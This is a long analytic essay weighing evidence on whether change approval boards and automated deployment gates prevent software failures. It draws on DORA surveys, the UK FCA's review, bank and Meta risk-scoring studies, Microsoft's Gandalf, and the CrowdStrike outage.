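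Hearn (2022), in *Accelerate and Farmers' Gates*, explains this with a saying from the rural community where he grew up, that a good farmer has good gates. A researcher could probably predict who farms well by inspecting the gates, but mending the gates wouldn't make a bad farmer a good one. Hearn suspects that some of the practices in *Accelerate* cause better performance and that others are only signs of it, but he doesn't say which kind change approval is.

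*Accelerate* encourages readers to treat its findings as causal. It reports 24 capabilities that "drive" improvements in delivery, including change approval processes. An endorsement at the front of the book praises it for proving "not just correlation but a causal link".

DORA argued in 2019 that experiments are often impossible because companies won't sacrifice profits to serve as a control group. That is a fair objection to assigning boards to whole companies at random. But a single large company could, for example, send a random half of its medium-risk changes to the board and compare the two halves. Even a modest trial like this would be better evidence about what boards prevent than another survey.

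DORA also points out that its main results recur from year to year. This is good evidence that they aren't due to chance, but it doesn't help against confounding. If companies put boards on their riskiest services every year, the survey results will be misleading in the same way every year. The delay is easier to accept as a real effect, because anyone can see a finished change waiting for a meeting, whereas nobody can directly observe the failures that a board prevented.

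### Closed data and interested sponsors

Ali also objects that DORA does not publish its raw data. Members of the British Polling Council, by comparison, must release complete tables, with the questions, within two working days of publishing a poll. His other complaint is that the companies behind the surveys gain financially when developers deploy as quickly as possible. Puppet, which sponsored the early surveys, sold tools for automating IT infrastructure, and Google Cloud now runs the programme.

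DORA's sponsorship doesn't make its findings wrong, and DORA has become more open about its methods. Fowler recalls that the early reports gave results without the reasoning behind them, which damaged their credibility, and that he and others persuaded the authors to explain their methods in *Accelerate*. DORA has since put the questions from its 2023 and 2024 surveys online. Outsiders can now judge the wording, but they would need the individual answers to check, for example, whether the result for approval boards holds among companies of similar size. Other surveys agree with DORA, but this is less reassuring because companies that sell deployment or database tools ran several of them.

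Keunwoo Lee, a software engineer, is more moderate in *A review of Accelerate*. He thinks most of the book's general advice is fine but doubts that the authors have validated it scientifically, and he calls their statistical language sloppy. The book's loose use of "negatively correlated" fits that complaint. Lee advises readers to work out from first principles whether a given improvement is the best use of their time. An organisation that releases every week and has few urgent changes might gain very little from abolishing its change approval board.

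### What changed in 2023

DORA has since changed its method in ways that address some of this criticism. Derek DeBellis, its lead researcher, described the changes in an interview with DX. Until 2022 the team fitted one large model to all the survey responses. In 2023 it built several smaller models, each for a specific set of hypotheses, because adding variables to a large model can distort the relationships among the other variables.

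Before writing the survey, the researchers now draw a diagram for each hypothesis that shows what they think causes what, including possible confounders. Software then uses the diagram to work out which variables they have to account for. For approval boards, the diagram would have an arrow from the riskiness of the service to the board and another from riskiness to failures, so the researchers would know to ask about risk. DORA acknowledged in 2023 that capturing every source of bias would take "50-hour-long surveys and omniscience".

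The researchers also adopted Bayesian statistics, which estimate how plausible different sizes of effect are. DeBellis gives the example of an effect between −0.2 and 0.2 on a ten-point scale, which he would treat as too small to matter. This is an advance for questions like the one about boards. In 2019 DORA could report only that it had found no evidence of fewer failures with boards. With the newer approach it could estimate how likely the effect is to be close to zero, although confounding could still bias the estimate.

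The failure question is also better because respondents in 2023 could enter any percentage from 0 to 100, according to DORA's *Survey Questions*. The table shows how the groups changed.

| Group | Share of sample, 2019 | Typical failure rate, 2019 | Share of sample, 2023 | Typical failure rate, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 20% | 0–15% | 18% | 5% |
| High | 23% | 0–15% | 31% | 10% |
| Medium | 44% | 0–15% | 33% | 15% |
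| Low | 12% | 46–60% | 17% | 64% |

In 2023 the top three groups, which had all given the same typical answer in 2019, clearly differed. The low group had been much slower than the medium group in 2019, but now the two had the same typical deployment frequency and lead time (between a week and a month). Low performers instead stood out for failed changes and slow recovery. Because "low performer" meant something different in 2023, the 2.6 ratio from 2019 may no longer hold.

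A failure rate of 64% means that about two in three releases needed repair. Some teams may work like that, but some respondents may have misread the question. DeBellis acknowledges that the delivery questions are awkward to analyse because many answers are ranges. He runs the cluster analysis in four ways to see whether the grouping depends on the technique, and has more confidence in the result if three roughly agree.

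Circularity was still a problem in 2023, when one of the main findings was that teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher software delivery performance. Lead time can include the wait for a review, depending on when a team commits its code, so some of that difference may be built into the measure, as it was with change approval boards.

DORA's published questions for 2023 include one about how long code review takes but none about external approval, so that year's survey, despite its better methods, produced no new result on approval boards. DeBellis told DX that in 2024 the team would focus on artificial intelligence, workplace environments and platform engineering (building shared internal tools for developers).

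## The UK regulator's review of one million changes

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked financial firms for data from their change records after a decade of serious IT failures in the industry. Most firms had told the regulator that their change management was mature, yet changes were consistently among the top causes of the incidents they reported. The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) analyses over a million production changes that firms made in 2019.

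The review's findings on approval seem to conflict. Change approval boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected no changes all year, but firms with longer-established governance had fewer failures.

### What the FCA collected

The main sample was 23 firms (eight wholesale, eight retail and seven insurers). The FCA asked each for 18 metrics, including the number of changes of each type, the incidents that followed and the share of those incidents that affected customers. A second questionnaire covered controls, budgets, testing and infrastructure. Four more firms gave the FCA all their change and incident tickets for a year. The FCA also held workshops with firms and sent company directors a confidential questionnaire, in which most said they were confident their firm could make changes without incident.

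An earlier pilot on 2018 data started with five firms but dropped one because its data were too poor. From the remaining four, the FCA concluded that firms were not using their approval boards as effectively as they could.

For the main review, the FCA scored each firm on how many incidents it had per change, how severe they were, how long they lasted on average and whether customers noticed them. It then grouped firms with similar scores and looked for what the best performers had in common. The FCA calls this score the "change success rate", although it combines several measures. The score includes harm that DORA's change failure rate ignores. But when a practice is associated with a better score, readers often can't tell whether those firms had fewer failures or just milder ones.

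### How often changes failed

The FCA says that 1.6% of changes caused an incident, or 13,767 incidents in total. But 13,767 incidents in a million changes would be about 1.4%, and in an annex the FCA mentions nearly 20,000 incidents, which would be about 2%. The totals may cover different sets of firms.

These rates aren't comparable with those in DORA's 2023 survey, because the FCA counted every logged change, including routine ones, while DORA asked people about their main application or service. All of the FCA rates are far below the 5% typical of even the best group in DORA's survey.

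Failed changes could cause serious incidents. Changes caused 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents in 2019 but 24% of those that firms classed as high severity.

Major changes are those that a firm considers high-risk or high-impact, and they usually need approval from management and a board. Firms made nearly 68,000 of them, and 3.8% caused an incident. The roughly 930,000 other changes led to about 11,200 incidents, a rate of 1.2%, so major changes were about three times as likely to cause one. The FCA describes the rate for major changes as about twice that for other changes, but the 1.6% it uses for comparison includes the major changes.

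Firms send changes to a board because they are risky, so this doesn't mean that boards make changes more dangerous. People at the workshops blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of splitting them up. Larger firms gave the example of changes required by regulation, which often have hard deadlines.

Emergency changes are a rough test of what happens when firms shorten the usual checks. Of the about 33,000 in the sample, 1.5% caused a new incident, slightly less than average. The rate should be higher if, as Fenton argues, changes that take an urgent route are the most likely to cause trouble. The FCA suggests that it could be low because emergency changes often respond to an incident that is already open. If the repair makes things worse, staff may add the damage to the existing ticket instead of recording a new incident.

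### Frequent releases, old systems and established governance

Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates than those with long release cycles. This supports DORA's argument about batch size with records that don't depend on anyone's opinion of boards. However, firms that released often also tended to have newer technology. Among those that released at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated deployment, and 89% made some use of microservices, small components that a team can release separately.

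Legacy systems were associated with more failures. S&P Global (2021) reports from the FCA's data that 33% of firms relied mostly on legacy infrastructure and another 58% used it for some functions. Firms that released frequently may therefore have had fewer failures partly because their systems were more modern, and 23 firms are too few to separate the two effects with much confidence.

Some results fit DORA's advice less well. Firms that described more of their development as DevOps had a slightly higher failure rate, although the FCA considered the sample too small to be conclusive. The FCA also criticised firms for relying heavily on manual testing and peer review, because both are prone to human error.

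The result most favourable to traditional controls is that firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had a lower share of changes that caused incidents. Most firms had put their current arrangements in place between six months and a year earlier. The FCA concluded that "robust governance" can reduce incidents, and it credited "strong governance" when it announced the review.

But the FCA measured how old the arrangements were, not how strong they were. Staff may get better at running a process the longer they use it. Failures could also have led firms to adopt new arrangements, because firms told the FCA that they reviewed their governance after major changes and lessons-learned exercises. A firm that had many failures would therefore be more likely to have new arrangements. The result also does not show that boards were the useful part, since a long-established system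 of peer review and automated tests would count as mature governance too.

I still take the result as a mild warning against abolishing a board overnight, because the firm would then have new governance, and firms with newer governance did worse in this sample.

### What an approval rate can show

Kosli, which sells software for automating change controls, uses the 90% figure to argue that the industry's trust in boards is misplaced. The FCA more cautiously says the figure raises questions about boards as a safeguard and may mean that many perform "more of a 'flight control' role". A board like that mainly coordinates changes, which is the role DORA recommends.

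An approval rate alone is weak evidence of how many failures a board prevents. Suppose a board receives 10,000 changes, and 140 of them (1.4%) would cause an incident. Even a perfect board would approve 98.6% of the changes, because it would reject only those 140. The table compares three imperfect boards.

| How the board works | Approval rate | Failures prevented, out of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 1,000 changes at random | 90% | 14 (10%) |
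| Rejects 1,000 changes and picks them well | 90% | 84 (60%) |
| Rejects nothing, but submitters fix half of the dangerous changes before the meeting | 100% | 70 (50%) |

One board can prevent six times as many failures as another with the same approval rate. The board that never rejects anything prevents five times as many failures as the one that rejects at random.

The FCA's figures for major changes are compatible with almost as wide a range of possible effects. Suppose boards rejected 1,000 of 10,000 major changes, and 3.8% of the remaining 9,000, or 342, caused incidents. If all the rejected changes were harmless, the boards prevented no incidents. If all of them would have caused incidents, the boards prevented 1,000 of 1,342, or about 75%. Neither extreme is realistic, but the approval and failure rates aren't enough to work out the true share between them.

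Rejections are also an incomplete record of what boards do. A board may send a change back for a better rollback plan and approve it a week later, which could be recorded as one approval and no rejections.

### Whether approvers can pick out the dangerous changes

Research at two banks suggests that this is hard with the information approvers usually get. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) studied 175,000 changes made in a year at the Dutch bank ING. About 2.4% of them caused a high-priority incident. ING's software gives each planned change a risk score based on fixed rules, and approvers use the score to judge whether the change is ready.

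The score was little better than guessing. It ranked a change that caused a high-priority incident above one that didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only 4% of the changes it rated high-risk caused such an incident. The best machine-learning model that Kapel and colleagues tried ranked such pairs correctly 71% of the time.

At the Royal Bank of Canada, the person requesting a change fills in a questionnaire about its risk. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the questionnaire identified only about 20% of the changes that later caused major incidents. Each change goes to about four approvers. A review takes ten minutes on average, and an approver may have to look things up in several unconnected systems.

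Their statistical model caught 63% of the dangerous changes and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. A board that used a model this accurate to decide on the 10,000 changes in the example would reject about 1,140 and prevent 88 of the 140 failures. That is close to the result for the board in the table that picks well, but it would still mean rejecting 12 harmless changes for every dangerous one. The estimate is also uncertain because the test included only 35 changes that had caused major incidents.

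Both banks' results could make risk assessment look worse than it is. The researchers could only identify dangerous changes by the incidents they caused, so those changes had all gone ahead. If an approver saw a high score and had the developer fix the change, the score would not count as a correct warning. Approvers may also know things the score leaves out, such as which teams tend to be careless. The studies are therefore better evidence about the information approvers receive than about the decisions they make.

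### The deterrent effect of review

A board that rejects nothing could still prevent failures if developers prepare more carefully because they expect questions. Some evidence suggests that review by colleagues has this effect. In *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024), engineers told interviewers that expecting a code review motivated them to meet their peers' standards. One said that she wrote better code because reviewers praised it, so praise can contribute to the effect as well as fear.

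*Engagement in Code Review* (2025) likens accountability between colleagues to a social contract. When a language model reviewed their code, engineers felt accountable to their own standards but no longer to their team.

Neither study measured whether fewer changes failed, and both concern code review among colleagues. A board of managers might have a stronger effect because managers have more authority, or a weaker one because they don't read the code. If the effect comes mainly from wanting the respect of one's own team, peer review already produces it.

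People who expect a review can also get better at passing it. Arulpragasam and colleagues warn that requesters who understand the bank's scoring rules can shape their answers to make a change look safer. Others may avoid the full process by calling a change an emergency. Emergencies made up 3–5% of changes across the FCA's sample but almost 20% at some firms. The FCA links emergency changes to old infrastructure. That may be the whole explanation, but developers avoiding the board would also produce high rates at some firms.

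### Records that would settle it

To find out what a board prevents, a firm would need to keep every version of each proposed change and the board's decisions, reasons and any conditions. It would also need to record what happened to rejected changes, including whether the team later released them unaltered, and link each incident to the change that caused it.

Even complete records can't show whether a change that never went ahead would have failed. To find out, a firm could have the board vote as usual on changes that are easy to reverse, but release them whatever the result. If the changes the board voted against failed no more often than the others, its votes predicted failure no better than chance. A failure rate ten times as high would mean the board was very good at identifying the changes likely to fail.

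To measure deterrence, the firm could instead send a random half of its changes to the board, but it would have to tell developers which changes will be reviewed before they start work. If they found out only after submitting, they would have prepared every change for review, and the two groups would not differ in preparation.

The FCA did not run a trial of this kind or compare firms with and without boards. Its data covered one year in one heavily regulated industry, and its findings about what successful firms have in common are correlations.

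Records of failures will improve under new rules that take effect on 18 March 2027. The FCA's *Reporting operational incidents* sets out these rules, which apply to almost all the firms the FCA regulates. According to the law firm TLT, a firm's final report on an incident will have to include the root cause. Researchers would still need the approval history of the changes involved, and of similar changes that caused no incident.

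In some incidents, the firm's own change approval board will have had no chance to intervene. The FCA's *Minimising the impact of operational disruptions*, with figures up to 2024, reports that problems at third parties are the leading cause of disruption. In the 2019 sample, most firms did not effectively track their suppliers' changes.

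## Automated gates measured at Microsoft and Meta

The FCA could count approvals and incidents, but it couldn't tell which changes a board should have stopped. Microsoft and Meta are better able to tell this for automated gates, because they log which changes their software flags and trace incidents back to the change responsible. Their figures come from logs rather than opinions, but the engineers who published them chose what to count, and most worked for the companies and were assessing systems they had helped to build.

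A gate can err by stopping good changes or letting bad ones through. Precision is the share of stopped changes that were bad, and recall is the share of bad changes that the gate stopped. A gate that stopped every change would have perfect recall but very low precision. Meta's researchers usually report recall as the share of serious incidents "captured" when the company holds back a given share of changes.

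### Facebook and OANDA, 2008 to 2014

Before companies scored individual changes, the main worry about automated release was that more deployments would mean more serious failures. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) compared the monthly numbers of deployments and failures over a period in which Facebook's engineering staff grew 20-fold and its code 50-fold. The failure counts came from a database in which employees had logged over 4,750 failures at three levels of severity.

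Critical failures barely rose as deployments increased. In the trend lines that Savor and colleagues fitted, 10,000 extra deployments a month were associated with about 4 more critical failures, 13 more medium-priority failures and 61 more low-priority failures.

This doesn't show that frequent deployment kept critical failures down, because Facebook was also investing heavily in tools and tests. Quality did slip for a while when output per developer surged in 2009 and early 2010. Urgent fixes became more common, and the company then gave up some speed to improve quality.

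Facebook also kept a release engineering team, separate from the development teams, that could send updates back. It judged the risk of each update from the update's complexity, the calibre of the team that wrote it and the developers' history. Because Facebook automated so much of the work, the release engineering team didn't have to grow as deployments multiplied.

OANDA, a currency-trading firm with about 80 developers, had no failure database, so the researchers assumed that any redeployment within 48 hours repaired a critical failure. This is a poor measure, since a team that releases often will also redeploy within 48 hours for ordinary reasons.

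OANDA's experience with its customers is more informative. Several banks ran its trading software on their own machines and refused continuous updates, so each of their releases bundled thousands of changes. When a release failed, developers found it much harder to isolate the cause. This is the batch-size problem DORA describes, seen in two versions of the same product, but the evidence is the engineers' recollections.

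OANDA's worst failure cost it a significant sum within seconds. An automated test had caught the bug, but staff ignored the result because the tests raised so many false alarms. Senior managers first wanted a more complicated approval process and a separate testing team. The engineers persuaded them to improve the tests instead and to consider the results in every release decision. A gate with good recall can therefore still fail if its precision is poor, because people learn to ignore it.

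### How Gandalf stops a rollout

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has more than 300 deployments on a typical day. Each update goes to test machines first, then to small "canary" and "pilot" groups, and then to one production region after another. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the software that monitors this process and halts bad updates.

The hard part is knowing which update to halt. Machines in a large cloud fail all the time for unrelated reasons, and on any day about 45% of Azure's clusters receive several updates. Gandalf works through the problem in five steps:

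1. **Group the errors.** It strips details such as customer numbers from error messages and groups similar messages into one type of fault.
2. **Detect an anomaly.** It uses the past 30 days to forecast how often each type of fault should occur in a given hour. A count more than four standard deviations from the forecast is an anomaly.
3. **Compare the timing.** Each fault counts as a vote against every update that reached the machine before the fault, and as a veto for every update that arrived afterwards. Votes count most when the fault came within an hour of the update.
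4. **Compare the location.** It discards an update as a suspect unless the update's rollout can account for at least 80% of the machines with the fault. Of the remaining suspects, it picks the one with the highest timing score.
5. **Decide.** A statistical classifier considers how many clusters, machines and customers the fault has affected. If the impact is large enough, Gandalf stops the rollout and sends the team a ticket with the evidence.

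In the third step, Gandalf scores each time window by taking the logarithm of (votes − vetoes + 1) ÷ (vetoes + 1) and multiplying it by a weight that falls from 8 for the shortest window to 1 for the longest. Suppose 40 faults occurred within an hour after a network update (votes), and only 3 in the three days before it (vetoes). The ratio is 38 ÷ 4, or 9.5, which gives a high score. If a storage update also had 40 faults in the hour after it but 30 in the days before, its ratio is 11 ÷ 31, or about 0.35. The logarithm is negative, so the storage update is unlikely to be the cause, because the machines were already failing before it arrived.

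Gandalf runs a quick analysis that takes about five minutes and a slower one that takes about three hours and covers the previous 30 days. The longer period helps catch faults that take time to appear. One network update crashed machines between 24 and 72 hours after installation, and Gandalf traced the crashes to it even though many other updates were under way.

### What Gandalf's accuracy figures mean

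Li and colleagues report that in 2018 Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on the machines that host customers' work, with a precision of 92.4%, which implies about 13 false alarms. They also report a recall of 100%, by which they mean that no bad rollout caused a high-severity outage in that period.

Real outages are a good test, but this one leaves out smaller failures that got through. The result also isn't due to Gandalf alone. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* shows it as one of four layers, alongside tests that can catch faults before release, the policy of releasing in stages, and simpler monitors for each component.

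For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf made decisions on over 1,200 regional deployments. It raised 39 alarms, of which 2 were false, and it missed 2 real problems. Precision was therefore 37 out of 39, or 94.9%, as the paper reports. The paper also reports recall of 99.8%, but by its own counts Gandalf caught 37 of 39 real problems, which is also about 94.9%. The 99.8% matches the share of approved deployments that turned out to be fine (about 1,159 of 1,161). Most deployments are fine, so a gate that approved all 1,200 would have scored about 97% on that measure.

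Gandalf stopped 99.2% of suspicious rollouts of machine software before they reached general production, but it still depended on people. Engineers can raise or lower the weight of particular faults, for example if they know that a certain error usually means a bug. When the researchers removed the weights engineers had set for new types of fault, recall fell by 73%.

People also overruled Gandalf. In one case, it halted an update to the service that allocates computing resources because failures had appeared in a different service. The team was sure from past experience that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager bypassed the stop. Gandalf halted the update again at the next stage. This time the team investigated properly and found that its update had caused the failures. A board that included the same experienced engineers might well have approved the update too.

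Before Gandalf, Azure's teams relied on emails, approval from several parties and the judgement of experienced staff. With Gandalf, rollouts across the whole fleet took less than half as long. This directly compares an automated gate with human approval, but only on speed, because Li and colleagues don't give a matching failure rate for the old process.

### Holding the riskiest changes

Gandalf can act only after a bad update has started to cause faults somewhere. Another kind of gate estimates the risk of each change before release and holds the riskiest changes for closer review. Its usefulness depends on how well its estimates separate bad changes from good ones.

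Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes, of which 100 are bad, and has enough reviewers to examine 1,000. The table compares reviewing 1,000 changes chosen at random with reviewing the riskiest 1,000, assuming those contain 40% of the bad changes.

| | 10% held at random | Riskiest 10% held |
|---|---|---|
| Bad changes held | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless changes held | 990 | 960 |
| Precision | 1% | 4% |
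| Bad changes among the 9,000 released | 90 | 60 |
| Failures prevented if reviewers spot half the bad changes they see | 5 | 20 |

For the same amount of reviewing, the company prevents four times as many failures as it would by selecting changes at random. To hold 40 bad changes by random selection, it would need to review 4,000. Even with the better selection, 24 out of every 25 changes reviewed are harmless, and reviewers never see 60 of the bad ones.

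Meta's version is the Diff Risk Score ("diff" is the company's word for a proposed code change). *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of calculating it. At the time, Meta used logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature of a change from past incidents and combines the weighted features into a probability that the change will cause an incident. The features include how many files the change touches, whether an earlier change to those files caused an incident, whether the files belong to a critical service, and how experienced the author is.

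This model doesn't read the code, so the mistake over pence wouldn't affect the score for the online shop's fraud-check rule. The score would probably be high if the payment files had caused trouble before, and low otherwise.

The researchers therefore also trained language models on past changes, each labelled 1 if it had caused a serious incident and 0 if it hadn't. The model takes the title, test plan and code of a new change and outputs the probability that its label is 1, which is used as the risk score. The best model had already been trained on Meta's older code changes, and it beat a model more than twice its size that hadn't.

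They tested the models on about 181,000 changes from the summer of 2023, of which 305 caused serious incidents. Meta's staff investigate every serious incident and record what triggered it, so the labels are better than in most research of this kind, where researchers guess the cause from later repairs.

| Share of changes held | Incidents captured, logistic regression | Incidents captured, best language model | Changes held for each bad one (language model) |
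|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

The language model's 42.3% is close to the 40% in the invented example, but bad changes are much rarer at Meta, at about 1 in 600. A reviewer who examined the riskiest 10% would see 139 harmless changes for every dangerous one and would find it hard to stay alert.

"Captured" means only that the model would have held the change. The researchers applied the models to past changes that had all gone ahead, so nobody knows how many of the incidents a closer look would have prevented.

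Amazon's Prime Video reports much better figures. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a model that uses only the code change had a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 78.8% on 2024 data. About 5% of Prime Video's commits have caused incidents, so bad changes are far easier to find there than at Meta.

Precision also depends on how common bad changes are in the test data. If the usual 5% of commits in the Prime Video data were bad, the model would flag about 425 of 10,000 commits, and 394 would be bad. Researchers often test on data with many more bad cases than normal. If half of the test commits were bad, the same test scores would mean that the model flags about 990 of 10,000 ordinary commits, with a precision of only about 40%. That would still be useful for deciding what to review, but not for blocking changes automatically.

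### What happened when Meta relaxed its freezes

Companies often impose a code freeze, a ban on most changes, when an outage would be especially costly, such as around Black Friday. A freeze stops good and bad changes alike. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta replaced the freeze with a selective gate.

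Meta first asked experts in each area to list the most important parts of the code, and held any change that touched them. On past data, this rule would have held 27.3% of all changes and caught 38% of those that caused serious incidents. A model that scored files would have caught 56% while holding the same share of changes, and one that scored each change as a whole would have caught 60.8%.

None of these studies directly compares how many failures an automated gate and a board prevent. The nearest substitute is this comparison of experts with models, in which the experts did better than chance but much worse than the models. However, the experts chose parts of the code in advance, whereas a board considers each change. They were also asked which code was most important, which isn't always the code most likely to break. If the incidents they captured were the worst ones, a simple count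 would undervalue their choices.

Meta then used the models to gate real changes. During a busy July, the file model held 26% of changes, and no change caused a major incident. Over the winter holidays, Meta switched to the model for whole changes, which held 16%. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes went ahead and there were 52% fewer serious incidents.

Incidents per released change fell by about two-thirds, but the model probably doesn't account for the whole drop. In the historical test, it caught 60.8% of bad changes when it held 27.3% of all changes, and it would catch fewer when holding 16%. Even if Meta had screened nothing the year before, and every bad change the model held had stayed out, screening would have lowered the rate by only a little over half. Developers may have been more careful because they knew about the scores, tests may have improved, or the previous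 winter may have been unusually bad.

In practice, the model selected which changes needed a person's decision. A developer whose change was held could wait until the freeze ended, rework the change, or explain why it had to go out, which sometimes required an expert's approval. In both periods, about a third of the held changes went out after such an explanation.

### A randomised trial of extra review

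Meta has run a randomised trial to test whether extra attention to risky changes helps. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% over five weeks. Half went through normal peer review. For the other half, software assigned an additional reviewer who knew the code. It also warned authors who tried to release a change without approval from that reviewer or another well-qualified one. Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

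Changes in the second group received 6% more comments, and their authors abandoned them 13% more often. The share whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold was 9.6% higher. Reviewers didn't formally reject significantly more changes, so authors apparently withdrew or reworked their changes after reading the comments. The time from submission to release rose by less than 0.5%, probably because the changes were already waiting for ordinary review.

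The trial assigned the extra reviewer at random, so it avoids the confounding that weakens the DORA surveys. It shows that a second reviewer can change what authors do while adding almost no time. Paraspatki and colleagues measured reviewing activity and risk scores, not incidents, so the trial doesn't show that fewer changes failed.

A lower risk score is weak evidence of a safer change. As with the Royal Bank of Canada's questionnaire, engineers may learn what lowers the score, especially since Meta wants to explain scores to them (Meta, 2025). The model reads a change's title and test plan as well as its code, so rewording the title or test plan might be enough to lower the score.

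A trial that measured incidents would have to be much bigger than this one. In the 2023 data, about 0.9% of the riskiest 5% of changes caused a serious incident. At that rate, each half of this trial would have had about 70 changes that caused one, and extra review would have had to prevent nearly a third of them for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. If a company as large as Meta would need many months to measure the benefit of one extra reviewer, an ordinary firm has little hope of measuring how many incidents its change approval board prevents.

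### Letting low-risk changes skip review

Meta has since begun to use the same scores to exempt changes from human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that had approved and released over 331,000 changes by the time of the study.

Many of the changes come from an AI agent that follows a "runbook", a set of prepared instructions for one kind of task, such as deleting unused code. For one of these changes to be released without a person reading it, it must pass several checks:

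- The runbook must have a clean record over the past 60 days, with no production incidents, few reversals, few rejections by people and enough released changes to judge by.
- The change must not touch certain code, such as anything covered by the US financial-reporting rules known as SOX.
- Its risk score must be among the lowest 20%, or the lowest 50% if the runbook is on a list of trusted ones.
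- A language model must read the code, find no sign of risk and be highly confident that every part of the change is safe.

Meta also limits how many changes each runbook can release per day, and raises the limit for those with good records. A runbook's permission to release changes without review depends largely on its measured record, and a runbook that causes an incident can lose that permission permanently. The standard threshold is much stricter for changes that people write, and only the safest 5% qualify.

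Adams and colleagues report that changes handled by RADAR caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and that engineers reversed them a third as often. These figures mostly reflect which changes RADAR accepts. In the 2023 test of the risk score, the safer half of changes caused incidents at about an eighth the rate of the riskier half, although both halves were reviewed the same way. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and anything its language model flags as risky, so one would expect a much lower incident rate even if automated review caught nothing further.

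The comparison also seems to include all 535,000 changes RADAR examined, even those it didn't release. If the incidents came only from the 331,000 it released, the rate for those changes was closer to one-thirtieth of the rate they were compared with, which is still very low.

Meta relaxed one of its thresholds from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues say that safety didn't suffer. But they don't give separate incident rates for before and after, so readers can't check whether the newly admitted changes were as safe as the rest. They acknowledge that the result isn't a causal estimate. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is hard to interpret because a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that closing a change used to take several times as long.

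RADAR's record is good evidence that a company can stop reviewing many simple changes by hand. It is little evidence of how to review difficult ones, because RADAR sends those to people. An organisation that replaced its board with a similar system would still have to decide who reviews difficult changes, such as a change to its payment rules.

Some of the changes that RADAR handled caused incidents. Meta's experts examined them and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of the faults. The experts judged with hindsight and knew that their own company's system had approved the changes. If they are right, though, adding a human reviewer would have delayed those changes without making them safer.

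## Outages in which automated checks let a bad change through

Companies seldom publish enough detail about an outage for outsiders to judge whether a person would have caught a fault that software missed. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare are exceptions. Each caused a worldwide outage when a bad change got past its automated checks, then published a post-mortem explaining what failed and why. CrowdStrike's change was a routine update to security data. Cloudflare's was a seemingly harmless change to access rights, so it is the closer parallel to giving an AI agent more permissions.

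### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update to the company's Falcon software. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Content updates, which tell Falcon what patterns of behaviour to look for, were not released in stages.

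CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new version of Falcon introduced a new type of pattern. A definitions file listed 21 fields for patterns of this type, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm as long as the 21st field held a wildcard, which accepts anything, because Falcon then never looked for a 21st value. Every check before the outage missed the mismatch:

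| Check | Why it passed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests during development | All the test patterns had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test, 5 March | The test pattern accepted any value |
| Four releases to customers, March and April | None of the patterns used the 21st field |
| Content Validator, 19 July | It assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values |

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. Falcon's list held only 20 values, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read a 21st. The validator had checked that the new pattern matched the definitions file but had not run it in Falcon.

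CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that connected later, but at first staff had to repair the crashed ones by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. About 99% of Falcon installations were back online by 29 July.

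CrowdStrike then added a check that compares the two field counts whenever it builds the program, and made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it. CrowdStrike now tests every new pattern before releasing it in stages, and lets customers decide when to receive it.

### Who might have stopped it

A change approval board would probably have let the update through, although this can't be tested. At a hearing reported in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024), the committee's chairman asked who had decided to launch the update. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, answered that it was part of a standard process that released 10 to 12 content updates a day. A board that met weekly would have had at least 70 updates to review at each meeting. The form for this one would have described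 two patterns of a type in use since March. It would have shown that both had passed the validator and that four earlier releases of that type had caused no problems. Under ITIL, that would be a standard change, which is approved in advance.

A customer's change approval board could insist on testing each new version of Falcon, but it had no chance to intervene here because content updates arrived without the customer's approval.

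A board at CrowdStrike might have done more good by reviewing the release process once than by reviewing each update. Washington University's form includes a question about how to undo a change, and a manager who doesn't know the code can still ask what happens if an update crashes the machines that receive it. The answer would have been that withdrawing the update wouldn't get them running again. Still, a board could easily have accepted the process, because CrowdStrike had reason to hurry when attackers change their methods quickly, and its validation had worked for a decade without such an incident, according to *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024).

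Peer review of the July patterns would probably have failed too, because the patterns matched the definitions file. A reviewer comparing the file with the program in February would have had a better chance of catching the error, but only by counting the fields in both, which software does more reliably.

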